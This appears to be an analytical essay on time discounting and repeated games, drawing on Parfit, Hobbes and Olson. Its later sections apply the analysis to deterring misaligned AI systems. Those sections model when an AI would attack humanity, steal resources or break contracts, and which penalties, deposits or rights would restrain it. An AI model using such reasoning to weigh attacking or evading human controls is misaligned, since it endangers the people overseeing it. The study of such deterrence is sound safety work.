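A general gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, provided he lives to see it. He believes he is gravely ill and has a one in four chance of surviving from each round to the next, which makes his effective discount factor 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. He calculates that a grab is worth 5.29 and cooperation 3.87, so he grabs. In fact he is perfectly healthy, and the grab defeated his own aims because it was worth 14 to him, while cooperation would have been worth 30.

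The general may still have acted sensibly. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), David Brink uses the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's distinction between objective reasons, which depend on the facts, and subjective reasons, which depend on what the agent believes or could reasonably believe. If his doctor misread the tests, the general had good subjective reasons for a choice that was objectively bad for him.

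Another general is healthy, knows it, and has a discount factor of 0.225. He makes the same calculation and the same choice, and suffers the same punishment. His grab was not self-defeating, because he got the stream of payoffs he valued more.

### Two myopic agents

Two fully myopic agents both defect and get 1 each, but if both had cooperated, each would have got 3 in that same round. Their policy is directly collectively self-defeating, because when both follow it without error, each does worse by its own short-sighted aim than if neither had followed it. This conclusion doesn't depend on giving the future any weight.

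Neither side made a mistake, since either would have got 0 by cooperating alone. Parfit imagines an argument between a group of people who all cooperate and a group who all look after themselves. The cooperators say they are better off, even in self-interested terms. The others reply that each cooperator is still passing up a gain, and is lucky to live among people who do the same. Parfit sides with neither, because the cooperators do better together but each does worse than he could have done. Since the Self-interest Theory is about what each individual should do, Parfit concludes that it doesn't fail in its own terms here.

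Parfit also says that if self-interested people had to choose a code of conduct to teach in schools, they would choose some version of morality. Two myopic agents would likewise welcome enforcement. Each would give up almost 2 points for a device that made both cooperate in the current round. But neither would give up any points now for a court that opened next round.

In Parfit's terms, a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not a true prisoner's dilemma, because one side's choice may affect what the other does later, so defecting is no longer clearly better for oneself. This is right for agents who care about later rounds. Fully myopic agents don't care about them, so they face a true dilemma in every round.

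### One agent over time

An agent's earlier choices can also harm its own later aims. An agent with δ = 0.2 gives full weight only to the current round, so in round one it cares little about round five, but when round five arrives, it cares about that round most. Its aim therefore shifts even though its discount factor stays the same.

| Aim the agent has in | Grab in round one | Always cooperate |
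|---|---|---|
| Round one | 5.25 | 3.75 |
| Any later round | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The grab served the aim the agent had when it acted but harmed the aim it had in every later round. From round two onwards, the agent has good reason to wish it had cooperated, but that doesn't make the grab self-defeating by the aim it had at the time.

Grabbing looks worse as a lifelong habit. Parfit's example is his own untidiness. At any moment he best achieves his present aims by not wasting energy on tidying, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at each later time. An agent that grabs whenever it can is in a similar position, because in every round after the first it lives with the results of its earlier grabs.

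Its position still differs from that of the Russian nobleman in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023), which takes the case from the philosopher Brian Hedden. The nobleman is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract that will send $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes.

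| | Ranking at 20 | Ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Donate only to the left | 1st | 4th |
| Never donate | 2nd | 2nd |
| Donate to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Donate only to the right | 4th | 1st |

At each age, donating to his current side serves his aims at that age better, whatever he does at the other age. He therefore makes both donations, which cancel each other out, and gets his third choice. He would have preferred never to donate at either age, so acting on his present aims has made things worse by his aims at both 20 and 60. The grab made things worse only by the agent's later aims.

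The nobleman could make an agreement with himself never to donate, because at 20 he already cares where the money will go when he is 60, and the agreement would suit him at both ages. The agent with δ = 0.2 would have to give up 1.5 points, measured by its round-one aim, for the sake of later rounds, and its gains from cooperating in those rounds would not make up for the loss. Fullhart suggests that a nobleman who kept changing sides could adopt a policy of never donating, and punish any lapse by donating to the opposite side after his next change of heart. This is a repeated game played by one person, and as in any repeated game, the policy works only if he cares enough, when he makes each choice, about what he will do later.

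### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of the claim that seizing power is self-defeating. He imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole suggests that injustice may be especially reasonable when it brings someone enough power to ignore the power of others.

Hobbes's reply appeals to self-interest. He considers agreements where the other party has already done its share, or where a government can enforce them, and argues that breaking these is a bad bet. Nobody can survive by his own strength alone, so everyone needs allies, and people won't knowingly take in or keep someone who breaks his word. They may do so by mistake, but he can't reasonably count on their mistakes for his safety. In the terms of repeated games, this is permanent punishment by a whole community.

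Hobbes applies the same reasoning to a rebel who takes the throne. The rebel could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and others learn from his success to take the throne from him in the same way. Hobbes judges the decision by what the rebel could foresee, not by how it turned out. Suppose a rebel with δ = 0.9 has one chance in ten of securing 5 points in every round for ever, worth 50. Otherwise he gets the usual 5, 1, 1, …, worth 14. Rebellion is then worth 17.6 on average, against 30 for keeping the peace.

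This reply works only on someone who cares about the loss Hobbes predicts. Hobbes assumes everyone does. He defines a law of nature as a rule, discovered by reason, that forbids people to do what would destroy their own lives. If the Foole's allies would kill him on the spot, the argument works even on a very short-sighted Foole. But if they need ten years to find him out, he can accept Hobbes's prediction and still prefer to break the agreement.

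Hobbes knew that people neglect the future, but he tended to describe this as a failure to see it. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* he writes that people's passions act as magnifying glasses, which make every small tax look like a great grievance, and that they lack the "prospective glasses" that would show them distant miseries. Seeing the future more clearly would help the general who was wrong about his health, but not someone who already foresees the misery and doesn't care about it.

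### Whether it is irrational to neglect one's future

A defender of Hobbes could answer that someone who doesn't care about his own future is irrational. Sidgwick held this view, writing in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter *as such* is to be regarded neither less nor more than *Now*". The political philosopher John Rawls agreed that equal concern for present and future is a feature of being rational. Philosophers call this requirement temporal neutrality. It allows people to discount events that may never happen, so the general who believed he was dying could give later rounds less weight because he might not live to see them. But his further factor of 0.9 violated the requirement, because he applied it even to rounds he was sure to see. For the healthy general, the whole factor of 0.225 was a violation.

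Parfit tests this view with an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his bias. He will often postpone a mild pain although he knows that this will make it much worse. The natural criticism is that a pain hurts just as much if it comes later. Proximus can reply that it also hurts just as much if someone else feels it, yet the Self-interest Theory allows people to choose a worse pain for a stranger over a milder one for themselves. He asks why the timing of a pain can't matter if it can matter who feels it.

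Parfit grants that Proximus will regret his past bias when the postponed pain arrives, as critics may warn him. But Proximus can still act on the same bias today, just as self-interested people can regret other people's selfishness when they suffer from it, and this doesn't make them regret their own.

In *Rationality and Time*, an article from the same year as the book, Parfit argues that nearly everyone also cares whether a pain is past or future. He imagines a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The patient either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. In that position, Parfit would much prefer the ten hours to be behind him, and he thinks most people would agree. Anyone who accepts this preference as rational can't also hold that the timing of a pain never matters. Parfit thinks it may be irrational to care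 less about the further future, but that nobody can be sure of this until they have settled why it would be.

According to Brink, it can matter who bears a loss even if it doesn't matter when. Someone who gives something up now for a greater benefit later is automatically compensated, but someone who gives something up for another person may get nothing back. For instance, an agent that refrains from a grab gives up 2 points in the first round, recovers them in the second, and is ahead from the third round on.

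Proximus might object that compensation in ten years' time is no use to him now, just as compensation to a stranger is no use to him. Brink answers that once we divide a life this way, there is no good place to stop dividing it. A person at a single instant exists too briefly to act or be compensated. Longer stretches of a life overlap, so it is unclear which of them should be compensated. Brink compares these stretches to the strands of a rope, and argues that the natural thing to consider is the whole person, as one would consider the whole rope.

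Parfit also argues that discounting can be rational because people usually share fewer memories, intentions and traits with their distant future selves than with their near ones, and it can be rational to care less where these connections are weaker. Brink objects that an addict would then have less reason to quit, because recovery would make him a very different person. This is a strong objection, since improving oneself is a standard example of prudence.

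Brink's appeal to compensation makes a good case against ordinary people who neglect their own futures, but it applies only if the same person makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit. A minister who raids the pension fund may leave the bill to his successors. If he holds back, they benefit and he isn't automatically compensated. The case against his raid then has to rest on what he owes to other people.

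Some short horizons are also easier to defend than others. Parfit describes a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Parfit thinks gradual discounting may be defensible, but finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52. The same criticism applies to an agent whose concern drops to zero at an arbitrary date.

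Even if Sidgwick and Brink are right that the healthy general is irrational, it doesn't follow that his coup defeated his own aims. Brink is mainly describing objective reasons, which on his view the general has whether or not he cares about his future. Temporal neutrality is therefore a standard that doesn't come from the general's own aims, though it may well be the correct one. A critic could reply that everyone who thinks clearly aims, by definition, at their own long-term good. Parfit discusses this reply and objects that making the claim true by definition makes it trivial. People who accept the definition would still need another word for what the general was actually trying to do.

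### Why self-defeat does not refute a theory

Many philosophers reject a theory if it is self-defeating. If they are right, the two myopic agents were following a bad theory, since they each got 1 when they could have had 3. Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject a theory.

One complaint about theories such as the Self-interest Theory is that they are inconsistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theory seems to imply that each player ought to defect and also that the two together ought not to. Fullhart replies that these are answers to different questions. What he calls the Act Perspective concerns what one player should do. The other player's choice is then part of the circumstances, and defecting is better whatever that choice is. The Pattern Perspective concerns what the pair should do. The options are then combinations of choices, and mutual cooperation is better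 than mutual defection.

A player who accepts both answers can act on only one of them, and Fullhart thinks it should always be the one from the Act Perspective. He imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship that controls them with electric-shock bracelets. The bracelets stop working, and there is no time to talk. If everyone took theirs off at once, they could overthrow the government, but anyone who does it without the others faces years of torture and then execution. They would do best as a group if they all took the bracelets off. But each person can be sure that somebody will lose their nerve, so each should keep theirs on. Acting on the Pattern Perspective would mean ignoring what they know about other people.

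If Fullhart is right, a myopic agent can agree that mutual defection is collectively self-defeating and still defect, because that fact gives it no reason to cooperate.

He also separates theories whose followers are certain to do badly from theories whose followers may do badly. The distinction is useful for repeated games. Two agents with δ = 0.2 who pursue their own aims are certain to get 1.25 each instead of 3.75, and they would need different payoffs or different aims to do better. Two agents with δ = 0.9 may also get stuck in permanent defection, but they can escape it by changing only what they expect of each other.

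Fullhart suggests that people are drawn to the Pattern Perspective because everyday dilemmas are repeated, and cooperation in repeated dilemmas is generally in each party's own interest. But cooperation is in a party's interest only if that party is patient enough, which in this game means having a discount factor of at least 0.5. For less patient parties, the two perspectives still differ even when the game is repeated.

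Parfit allows that some kinds of theory must not be self-defeating. He thinks morality is one, because it is meant to tell everyone how to act together. A constitution has a similar purpose. People choosing their society's rule about seizing power can reasonably reject "take it whenever you can", because all of them would do badly if everyone followed it. This is a good argument to use when choosing the rule, but it won't stop a general who has already decided to break it.

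### Inventing a horizon after the fact

Assuming a low enough discount factor can seem to rescue any grab from the charge of self-defeat. In this game, any value below 0.5 is enough. A bigger future loss requires a lower value, and at δ = 0 no future loss counts at all. A defender of a failed coup could always say that its leader must have cared only about the first week. Parfit makes a similar complaint about economists who say that whatever a person does maximises his utility. If this is true by definition, it tells us nothing about the person's long-term interests. Critics can cheat too, by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1 to make the grab self-defeating.

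The remedy is to establish the agent's horizon from evidence other than the grab itself. A general with a discount factor of 0.2 should be short-sighted elsewhere too. He should refuse to give up 1 point now for 4 points next round, because the 4 points are worth only 0.8 to him. With δ = 0.9 they are worth 3.6, and he should accept. His savings, his long-term contracts and his care for his health are all evidence of his horizon. His preparations for the coup are also evidence, since moving money abroad for his retirement would show that he was planning beyond the first week.

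The evidence also has to distinguish a general who didn't care about the future from the general who wrongly thought he was dying, since both would have turned down the same offer. Showing him his real test results would reveal the difference. The evidence also has to concern the aims he had when he acted. What he says from his cell is weak evidence, because by then he has reason to wish he had cared more about the future, or to pretend he never cared about it.

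Sometimes there is no such evidence, as when a ruler is new and little is known about them. An observer can still say that the grab defeated the ruler's own aims if the ruler's discount factor was above 0.5, and did not if it was below, but anything more definite would be a guess about what the ruler wanted.

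## What happens when a patient side faces a short-sighted one

Suppose one side has δ = 0.2 and the other has δ = 0.9. If the patient side opens with grim trigger, the short-sighted side grabs at once. The patient side can foresee this, so it must choose between losing the first round and defecting from the start.

| Course of play | Worth to the short-sighted side | Worth to the patient side |
|---|---|---|
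| Both always cooperate | 3.75 | 30 |
| The short-sighted side grabs, then both defect | 5.25 | 9 |
| Both defect from the start | 1.25 | 10 |

The patient side gets one more point by defecting from the start, so it defects. The two sides end up in the bottom row, although both prefer the top one. The short-sighted side's discount factor leaves the patient side 20 points worse off than it would be under steady cooperation.

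Greater patience would not help the patient side. At δ = 0.99 it would value steady cooperation at 300 and permanent defection at 100, but it still could not get the 300. A cleverer threat or promise would not help either, because nothing the patient side could credibly offer later would make up for the point or more that an agent with δ = 0.2 loses by cooperating now. Permanent defection is therefore the only equilibrium, however patient the other side is.

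All this assumes that the patient side knows whom it is dealing with. Suppose instead it thinks there is a probability q that its partner also has δ = 0.9 and will play grim trigger, and that otherwise the partner has δ = 0.2 and will defect. Opening with cooperation is worth 30 against the first kind of partner and 9 against the second, while opening with defection is worth 14 and 10. Cooperation is the better opening if q is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent, so the patient side should open with it unless it is nearly certain that its partner is short-sighted. Maor and Solan, in *Cooperation under incomplete information on the discount factors*, work out in general when two players who are unsure of each other's patience can cooperate fully.

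### The punisher's own patience

Under grim trigger, the punisher's patience hardly seems to matter, because defecting against a defector is the best reply even within a single round. Patience matters a great deal when the punisher would do better in the short run by not punishing.

In a simple example, a raider and a town each get a payoff of 3 in a peaceful year. In a year with a raid, the raider gets 5 and the town gets 1. The town can retaliate the year after a raid. That year the town gets −1 and the raider gets −4, and then peace returns. If the town doesn't retaliate, the raids continue every year.

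A raider gains 2 points now and loses 7 points a year later, so the threat of retaliation deters it if its δ is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. The town has to give up 2 points now (−1 instead of 1) to gain 2 in every later year (3 instead of 1), which is worthwhile only if the town's δ is at least 0.5.

| | Town with δ = 0.9 | Town with δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Raider with δ = 0.9** | Peace | Raids, because the town would not retaliate |
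| **Raider with δ = 0.2** | Raids, because retaliation would not deter the raider | Raids, for both reasons |

The punisher's discount factor determines whether the threat of punishment is credible, and the grabber's determines whether a credible threat deters. People tend to overlook the top right cell, where a far-sighted general can safely seize power because the opposition won't bear the hardship of a general strike, even though he would have been deterred if he had expected one.

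Patience can also make an agent easier to coerce. Suppose a blackmailer demands 2 points now and credibly threatens to take 8 in the next round if refused. An agent with δ = 0.9 values the threatened loss at 7.2 and gives in, while one with δ = 0.2 values it at 1.6 and refuses. *Evolution of Impatience* makes this point with a player who must decide whether to give his opponent a gift that lowers his own payoff, while the opponent decides whether to drown him in burning oil. Threats of future burning can extract the gift from a patient player but not from an impatient one, because impatience works like a commitment not to give in.

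### Opponents who play only once

In the extreme case, a patient player faces a succession of opponents who each play one round. A firm with passing customers is roughly in this position. The opponents know what happened in earlier rounds but care only about their own, so together they behave like one opponent with δ = 0. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses games of this kind.

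In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both sides choose at the same time, every short-run player cheats, so the long-run player does too. The outcome can change if the short-run player moves first in each round and the long-run player then responds. With the usual payoffs, a short-run player gets 3 by cooperating, because the long-run player cooperates in return, but only 1 by cheating, because the long-run player cheats back immediately, so cooperating is better even for a player who doesn't care about later rounds.

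The long-run player can still take 5 by cheating an opponent who has already cooperated. If it does so once, all future opponents will cheat, so at δ = 0.9 its total payoff is 14 from cheating and 30 from cooperating, and it cooperates. Its patience now makes its cooperation credible, and the short-run players cooperate because they move first and the long-run player can respond if they cheat. If the short-run player moves second, however, it can't be punished after it cheats, and cooperation fails again.

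Short-run players always make a best reply to what they expect in the current round. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this limits both what a long-run player can achieve and how badly others can punish it. In one of their games, a short-run player has a move that would hold the long-run player to a payoff of −2. But that move always gives the short-run player −1, while another always gives it 2, so short-run players never use it and the long-run player can secure 0. A player in the same position who cared about later rounds might have been able to make the threat of −2 credible.

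Within these limits, something like the folk theorem still holds. A sufficiently patient long-run player can sustain any average payoff that is compatible with its opponents' best replies and higher than the payoff they can hold it to. But this requires that opponents can check the probabilities it uses when it randomizes, as well as the actions it takes.

Another of their examples shows why. The long-run player does best by choosing with equal probability between two actions. Given its opponents' best reply, one action gives it 4 and the other gives it 2, so it averages 3. It can sustain that average if its opponents can verify that it tossed a fair coin. If they see only the action, it is tempted to choose the 4 every time, and only a worse future after each 4 can remove the temptation. The worse future cancels the extra gain, so the player never averages more than 2 at any discount factor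 below 1. A long-run player can thus do permanently worse because its opponents are short-sighted, even when they do not cheat it.

### Trading early payoffs for late ones

Two sides with different discount factors can also benefit from trading payoffs over time. The short-sighted side puts more weight on the early rounds than the patient side does, so they could agree that the short-sighted side gets its reward early and the patient side gets its reward late. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, prove that such trades can give two players combinations of payoffs that would be impossible if they discounted equally. They also prove that players cannot sustain some of these trades in equilibrium, however patient they are.

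The prisoner's dilemma illustrates both results. Suppose the short-sighted side (δ = 0.2) grabs in the first round and the patient side (δ = 0.9) grabs in every later round, each time while the other cooperates. The short-sighted side gets 5 and then nothing, for a discounted total of 5. The patient side gets nothing and then 5 in every later round, for a discounted total of 45. Both prefer this to steady cooperation, which would give them totals of only 3.75 and 30.

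But from round two onwards the short-sighted side is supposed to accept 0 per round when it could secure 1 by defecting. It has already had its reward, so it defects. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (Kochov and Song, 2020) describes the trade as a loan in which the impatient player borrows from the patient one and repays later. Kochov and Song explain that in the prisoner's dilemma, a fully efficient loan would eventually push the borrower below what it could secure alone. Raising both discount factors does not help, because the borrower would be better off defaulting at any discount factor. Chen and Takahashi (2012) prove a folk theorem for unequal discounting that applies to payoff sequences which keep every player above what it could secure alone at each point in time, not just on average from the start.

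Repayment is easier when going along with it benefits the borrower in the same round. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested a game in which two players choose between two ways of coordinating. One gives the first player 6 and the second player 1, and the other reverses these payoffs. If they fail to coordinate, both get 0. With discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9, two possible agreements compare as follows.

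| Agreement | Worth at δ = 0.3 | Worth at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate, with the impatient player getting 6 first | 6.9 | 33.7 |
| The impatient player gets 6 twice, then the patient player gets 6 for ever | 7.9 | 50.5 |

Both players gain from the trade, and neither needs patience to keep to it. From the third round on, the impatient player gets 1 by complying and 0 by refusing.

The experiment involved 204 participants at Princeton, who could chat before each game. The researchers created the discount factors by giving each participant a separate chance of remaining active after each round. When one player had a 30 per cent chance and the other 90 per cent, the impatient player got the 6 for the first two or three rounds in nearly all games, and the patient player got it in the later ones. Even pairs with chances of 30 and 40 per cent coordinated more often than pairs in which both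 had 30 per cent, because the more impatient player usually took the 6 first. This is good evidence that people can find and keep such bargains, but only for games where keeping them is also the best reply within the round.

The prisoner's dilemma allows some smaller trades too. Balanquit (2011), in *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies*, considers a patient player who lets an impatient one grab in some rounds on condition that it cooperates in others. The tolerance has to recur, because if the patient player allows a few grabs and then expects permanent cooperation, the impatient player will face the same choice when the tolerance ends as it would have in round one, and will decide the same way. The prospect of regular future grabs gives it more reason to cooperate in the meantime.

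With the payoffs used here, several arrangements become possible once the short-sighted side's discount factor is slightly above 0.2. The punishment in each is permanent defection, which would be worth 10 to the patient side.

| Arrangement | Required patience of the short-sighted side | Required patience of the patient side | Worth to the patient side at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
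| The short-sighted side grabs every second round, and both cooperate otherwise | 0.37 | 0.84 | 14.2 |
| The sides take turns grabbing, and the short-sighted side goes first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 23.7 |
| The short-sighted side grabs three times, then the patient side grabs once, and so on | 0.201 | 0.87 | 10.6 |

The second row shows Balanquit's simplest scheme. His example sets T at 4 instead of 5, which lowers the two thresholds to 0.26 and 0.77. In the last row, the short-sighted side gives up 1 point every fourth round because it can grab in the next three. Over four rounds, the patient side gets 5 points once and nothing three times, barely more than the 4 points it would get from permanent defection.

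So patience lets a side make deals with quite short-sighted partners, but that side bears most of the burden and gets little of the benefit. At exactly 0.2, even these deals fail.

### Bringing the consequences forward

Someone who can't make an agent care about later rounds may be able to make the consequences of its actions arrive sooner. A long-run player can do this without any institution by responding within the same round. When the two sides choose simultaneously, courts, guards and contracts can do it.

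Suppose someone detects a grab with probability p and collects a penalty F in the same round. Grabbing then pays 5 − pF on average, and cooperating pays 3. The agent refrains if

pF ≥ 2.

This does not depend on the discount factor, so it works even at δ = 0. The penalty must be at least 4 if inspectors catch half of all grabs, and at least 20 if they catch one in ten.

The fine F also can't exceed what the agent can pay. If the agent has only the 5 points it has just taken, F can be at most 5, and inspectors must catch at least two grabs in five.

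A penalty that applies only to grabbing leaves mutual defection as a second equilibrium, as in the case of the guards who catch treasury thieves on the spot. If the penalty applies to every defection and the expected penalty, pF, is more than 2, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The patient side then doesn't need to guess what the short-sighted side expects.

Later punishment can still contribute a little. If grim trigger follows the penalty, an agent with δ = 0.2 also loses half a point in later rounds by grabbing, so pF needs to be only 1.5. But the penalty quickly loses its effect when it is delayed. If it is the only consequence and arrives one round late, this agent weights it at 0.2, so pF must be 10. If it arrives two rounds late, pF must be 50.

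A deposit removes the difficulty of collecting a penalty. The agent hands over 2 points at the start of the round and gets them back at the end unless it has grabbed. If detection is certain, the agent gains nothing by grabbing, and nobody has to pursue it or find its assets.

When the holder keeps deposits for longer, the agents that most need to have something at stake are the least willing to pay them. If a deposit would be returned one round later, an agent with δ = 0.2 values getting it back at only a fifth of its face value, so the deposit must be 10 points to deter defection. Tying up those 10 points for a round leaves the agent 8 points worse off by its own weighting, while cooperation gives it only 2 points more than mutual defection in that round, so it will refuse to pay.

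The short-sighted side must also trust whoever holds the deposit. A patient partner is a fairly safe choice. If it keeps a 2-point deposit that it owes, it gains 2 points once, but at δ = 0.9 it loses later cooperation worth 18 points if the short-sighted side stops dealing with it.

### Shorter rounds

Faster detection and response can restrain an agent without any penalty in the same round. If an agent gives a payoff one year away a weight of 0.2, the weight it gives a payoff one month away is

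0.2^(1/12) ≈ 0.87.

This agent's patience is far below the required 0.5 if its partner responds every year, but well above 0.5 if its partner responds every month.

This calculation assumes that shortening the round reduces all the payoffs in proportion. A month's grab must gain about a twelfth as much as a year's grab, as it would if an official could steal only the current month's revenue. If he could instead empty the whole treasury in a day, he would still gain 2 points by grabbing but would lose only a sixth of a point for each month of punishment.

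| What shrinks with the round | Gain from a grab | Weighted loss from later punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because rounds last a year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both the grab and the monthly loss | 0.17 | 1.16 |
| Only the monthly loss | 2 | 1.16 |

In the last row he grabs. Even responding every second would not change this, because at this discount factor a loss of 2 points a year adds up to at most about 1.24 points. Anyone relying on quick responses therefore also has to divide up the prize, for example by releasing the treasury's money in monthly instalments.

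Shorter rounds don't raise the per-round discount factor when δ = 0, since the twelfth root of 0 is still 0. They also don't raise it for an agent that discounts by move instead of by elapsed time. If such an agent gives its next move a weight of 0.2, it does so whether that move comes in a year or in a minute.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening powerful AI systems with legal penalties would achieve little under present law, because a misaligned system already expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it and so has "nothing to lose" by attacking. For example, if an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.

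In the notation used here, the AI expects P whether it behaves well or badly. A patient AI is then no easier to deter than a fully myopic one, because good behaviour doesn't give either of them a better future. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make the AI's future better after good behaviour than after an attack. Deterrence requires such a difference, but the AI must also give it enough weight.

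The proposal has a small-scale part and a large-scale part that require different amounts of patience. The small-scale part concerns ordinary trade. Salib and Goldstein describe a buyer and a seller with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without an enforceable contract, the buyer does best by keeping both the goods and the money, and the seller does best by taking payment and not delivering. If the contract is enforceable, a court makes whoever breaks it pay damages and some costs.

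| | No contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| One party breaches | 5 for that party, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Breach now yields 2 instead of 5, so performing is better. Trusting the other party is also safer, since a party that performs gets 2 even if the other breaches. If the court acts at once, even an AI that gives no weight to the future has a reason to perform.

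Because real courts take time, a party that breaches can keep the 5 now and pay the 3 later. It will perform only if it weights the later payment at 2/3 or more. For an AI with an annual discount factor of 0.2, that means the court has to collect within about three months. A smart design for such an AI would use escrow or deposits that it gets back immediately, and leave lawsuits for more patient parties.

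Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract not to attack humanity would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. The AI would instead have to hold back because it values future trade. They argue that each exchange creates new wealth, and that the long-run value of trade will quickly exceed what either side could take by force today.

How much the AI must value the future depends on how much an attack would bring. Let G be what it gains now by attacking instead of trading for another round, and L what it then loses in each later round. The required patience is

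δ* = G/(G + L).

This is the earlier formula, with G for T − R and L for R − P. If an attack gains as much as ten rounds of trade, δ* is about 0.91, and if it gains as much as a hundred, δ* is about 0.99. When the gains from trade grow, they count for more, but mainly to agents that were already patient. Suppose an attack would cost the AI 2 points in the next round, with the loss growing by 10 per cent in each round after that.

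| Discount factor | Value of lost trade without growth | Value with 10 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 180 |

Growth makes the deterrent ten times as large for the patient AI but barely changes it for the short-sighted one. Even if the gains doubled every round, they would be worth only 0.67 to the short-sighted AI. The "astronomical" returns that the article predicts therefore give an AI a reason to keep the peace only if it weights distant rounds heavily.

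Salib and Goldstein can reasonably reply that their argument concerns systems that pursue goals through long-term plans, and that a system with very little interest in the future would be unlikely to carry out a plan lasting years. This narrows the problem, but such a system could still steal funds or sabotage a competitor if the reward came quickly. A system that can make long plans also doesn't necessarily have a δ of 0.99.

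They also confine the proposal to "moderately powerful" systems, which could harm humanity but might lose a war. This restriction helps with short-sighted systems, largely independently of trade, because a swift defeat works like a penalty in the same round and can deter even an AI with δ = 0. For example, if an attack has an even chance of immediately bringing 5 points and otherwise fails immediately and brings nothing, it is worth 2.5 in the current round, less than the 3 from peaceful trade.

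Letting a short-sighted AI own property gives humans only limited leverage over it. An agent with δ = 0.2 would save 1 point only if it got back at least 5 in the next round, so it will tend to spend what it earns and have little left for a court to seize. Humans could instead reward it with something it uses immediately, such as computing time, and cut off the supply as soon as it breaks an agreement. This approach would depend more on rapid enforcement than on the AI's stake in the future.

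Even a patient AI has to believe that its rights will last. If it has δ = 0.9 but expects an even chance of repeal before each new round, its effective discount factor for the benefits of trade is 0.45. With the usual payoffs, that is too low for steady cooperation. Salib and Goldstein reject a bare promise not to shut AIs down, partly because humans would give up more by keeping it as AI labour became more valuable. Humans who expected AIs to grow stronger would also be tempted to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights should be more credible because humans gain from the trade as well. But this works only if humans are patient enough too. A government that cares mainly about the next few months might confiscate a profitable AI's assets, even if the loss of later trade would make its country poorer.

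Another objection is that very capable AIs may eventually want nothing that humans can sell. The article's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even if it is better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either producing research worth 100 points or doing maintenance that its data centre needs. If humans can do the maintenance in ten hours, the AI gains by paying them anything less than 100 points to do it.

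This is a good argument against the claim that human labour will soon become worthless, but it only compares trading with not trading. An AI considering an attack would compare trading with taking the humans' land, energy and computers. Comparative advantage implies that L stays above 0, but G may grow much faster than L as the AI becomes more powerful. If L is 2 and G rises from 10 to 100, the required patience rises from 0.83 to 0.98. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them.

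One argument for contracts is that they break one high-stakes game into many small ones. Contracts can make each trade too small to be worth cheating on, but they don't reduce the gain from an attack. For an AI with an annual discount factor of 0.2, trade that yields an extra 2 points a year is worth at most about 1.24 points in total, however many transactions it is divided into. Restraining that AI would also require limits on how much it could seize at once.

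## A model in which a superintelligence trades, taxes or steals

Salib and Goldstein confined their proposal to AI systems that might lose a war with humanity. In *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (November 2025), the economist Henry Thompson also considers systems that could not lose. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that cares nothing for human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc. Thompson argues that even if it could take all the zinc at any time, it would often leave some behind, for reasons economists had already used to explain the behavior of bandits.

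### Why a bandit might settle down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory year after year, yet most people there apparently much preferred him to roving bandits, who robbed a place and moved on. Olson argues that people who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of their output, because they then have a reason to produce more.

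The stationary bandit also gains from looking after his subjects, and Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle. If he takes a third of all income in taxes, he will spend money on public order as long as each extra dollar raises total income by at least three dollars, because he then gets his dollar back. Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' income an "encompassing interest".

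An autocrat who expects to stay in power still takes as much as he can over time. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a ruling majority that also earns money in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat would. Suppose the autocrat's preferred tax rate is one third, and at that rate one more dollar of tax would shrink national income by three dollars. He would lose a dollar of revenue from the smaller income, which cancels the dollar he gained. A majority that earns a third of the country's income would also lose a dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

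All this depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. If he cares only about the coming year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. At the extreme, he behaves like a roving bandit. Olson remarks that subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

### Sanctions and escape

In Thompson's simplest case, people can still punish the AI. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then choose whether to impose a sanction. The AI would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather buy than be punished for stealing. It therefore buys if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do if punishing it leaves them better off than letting it stand.

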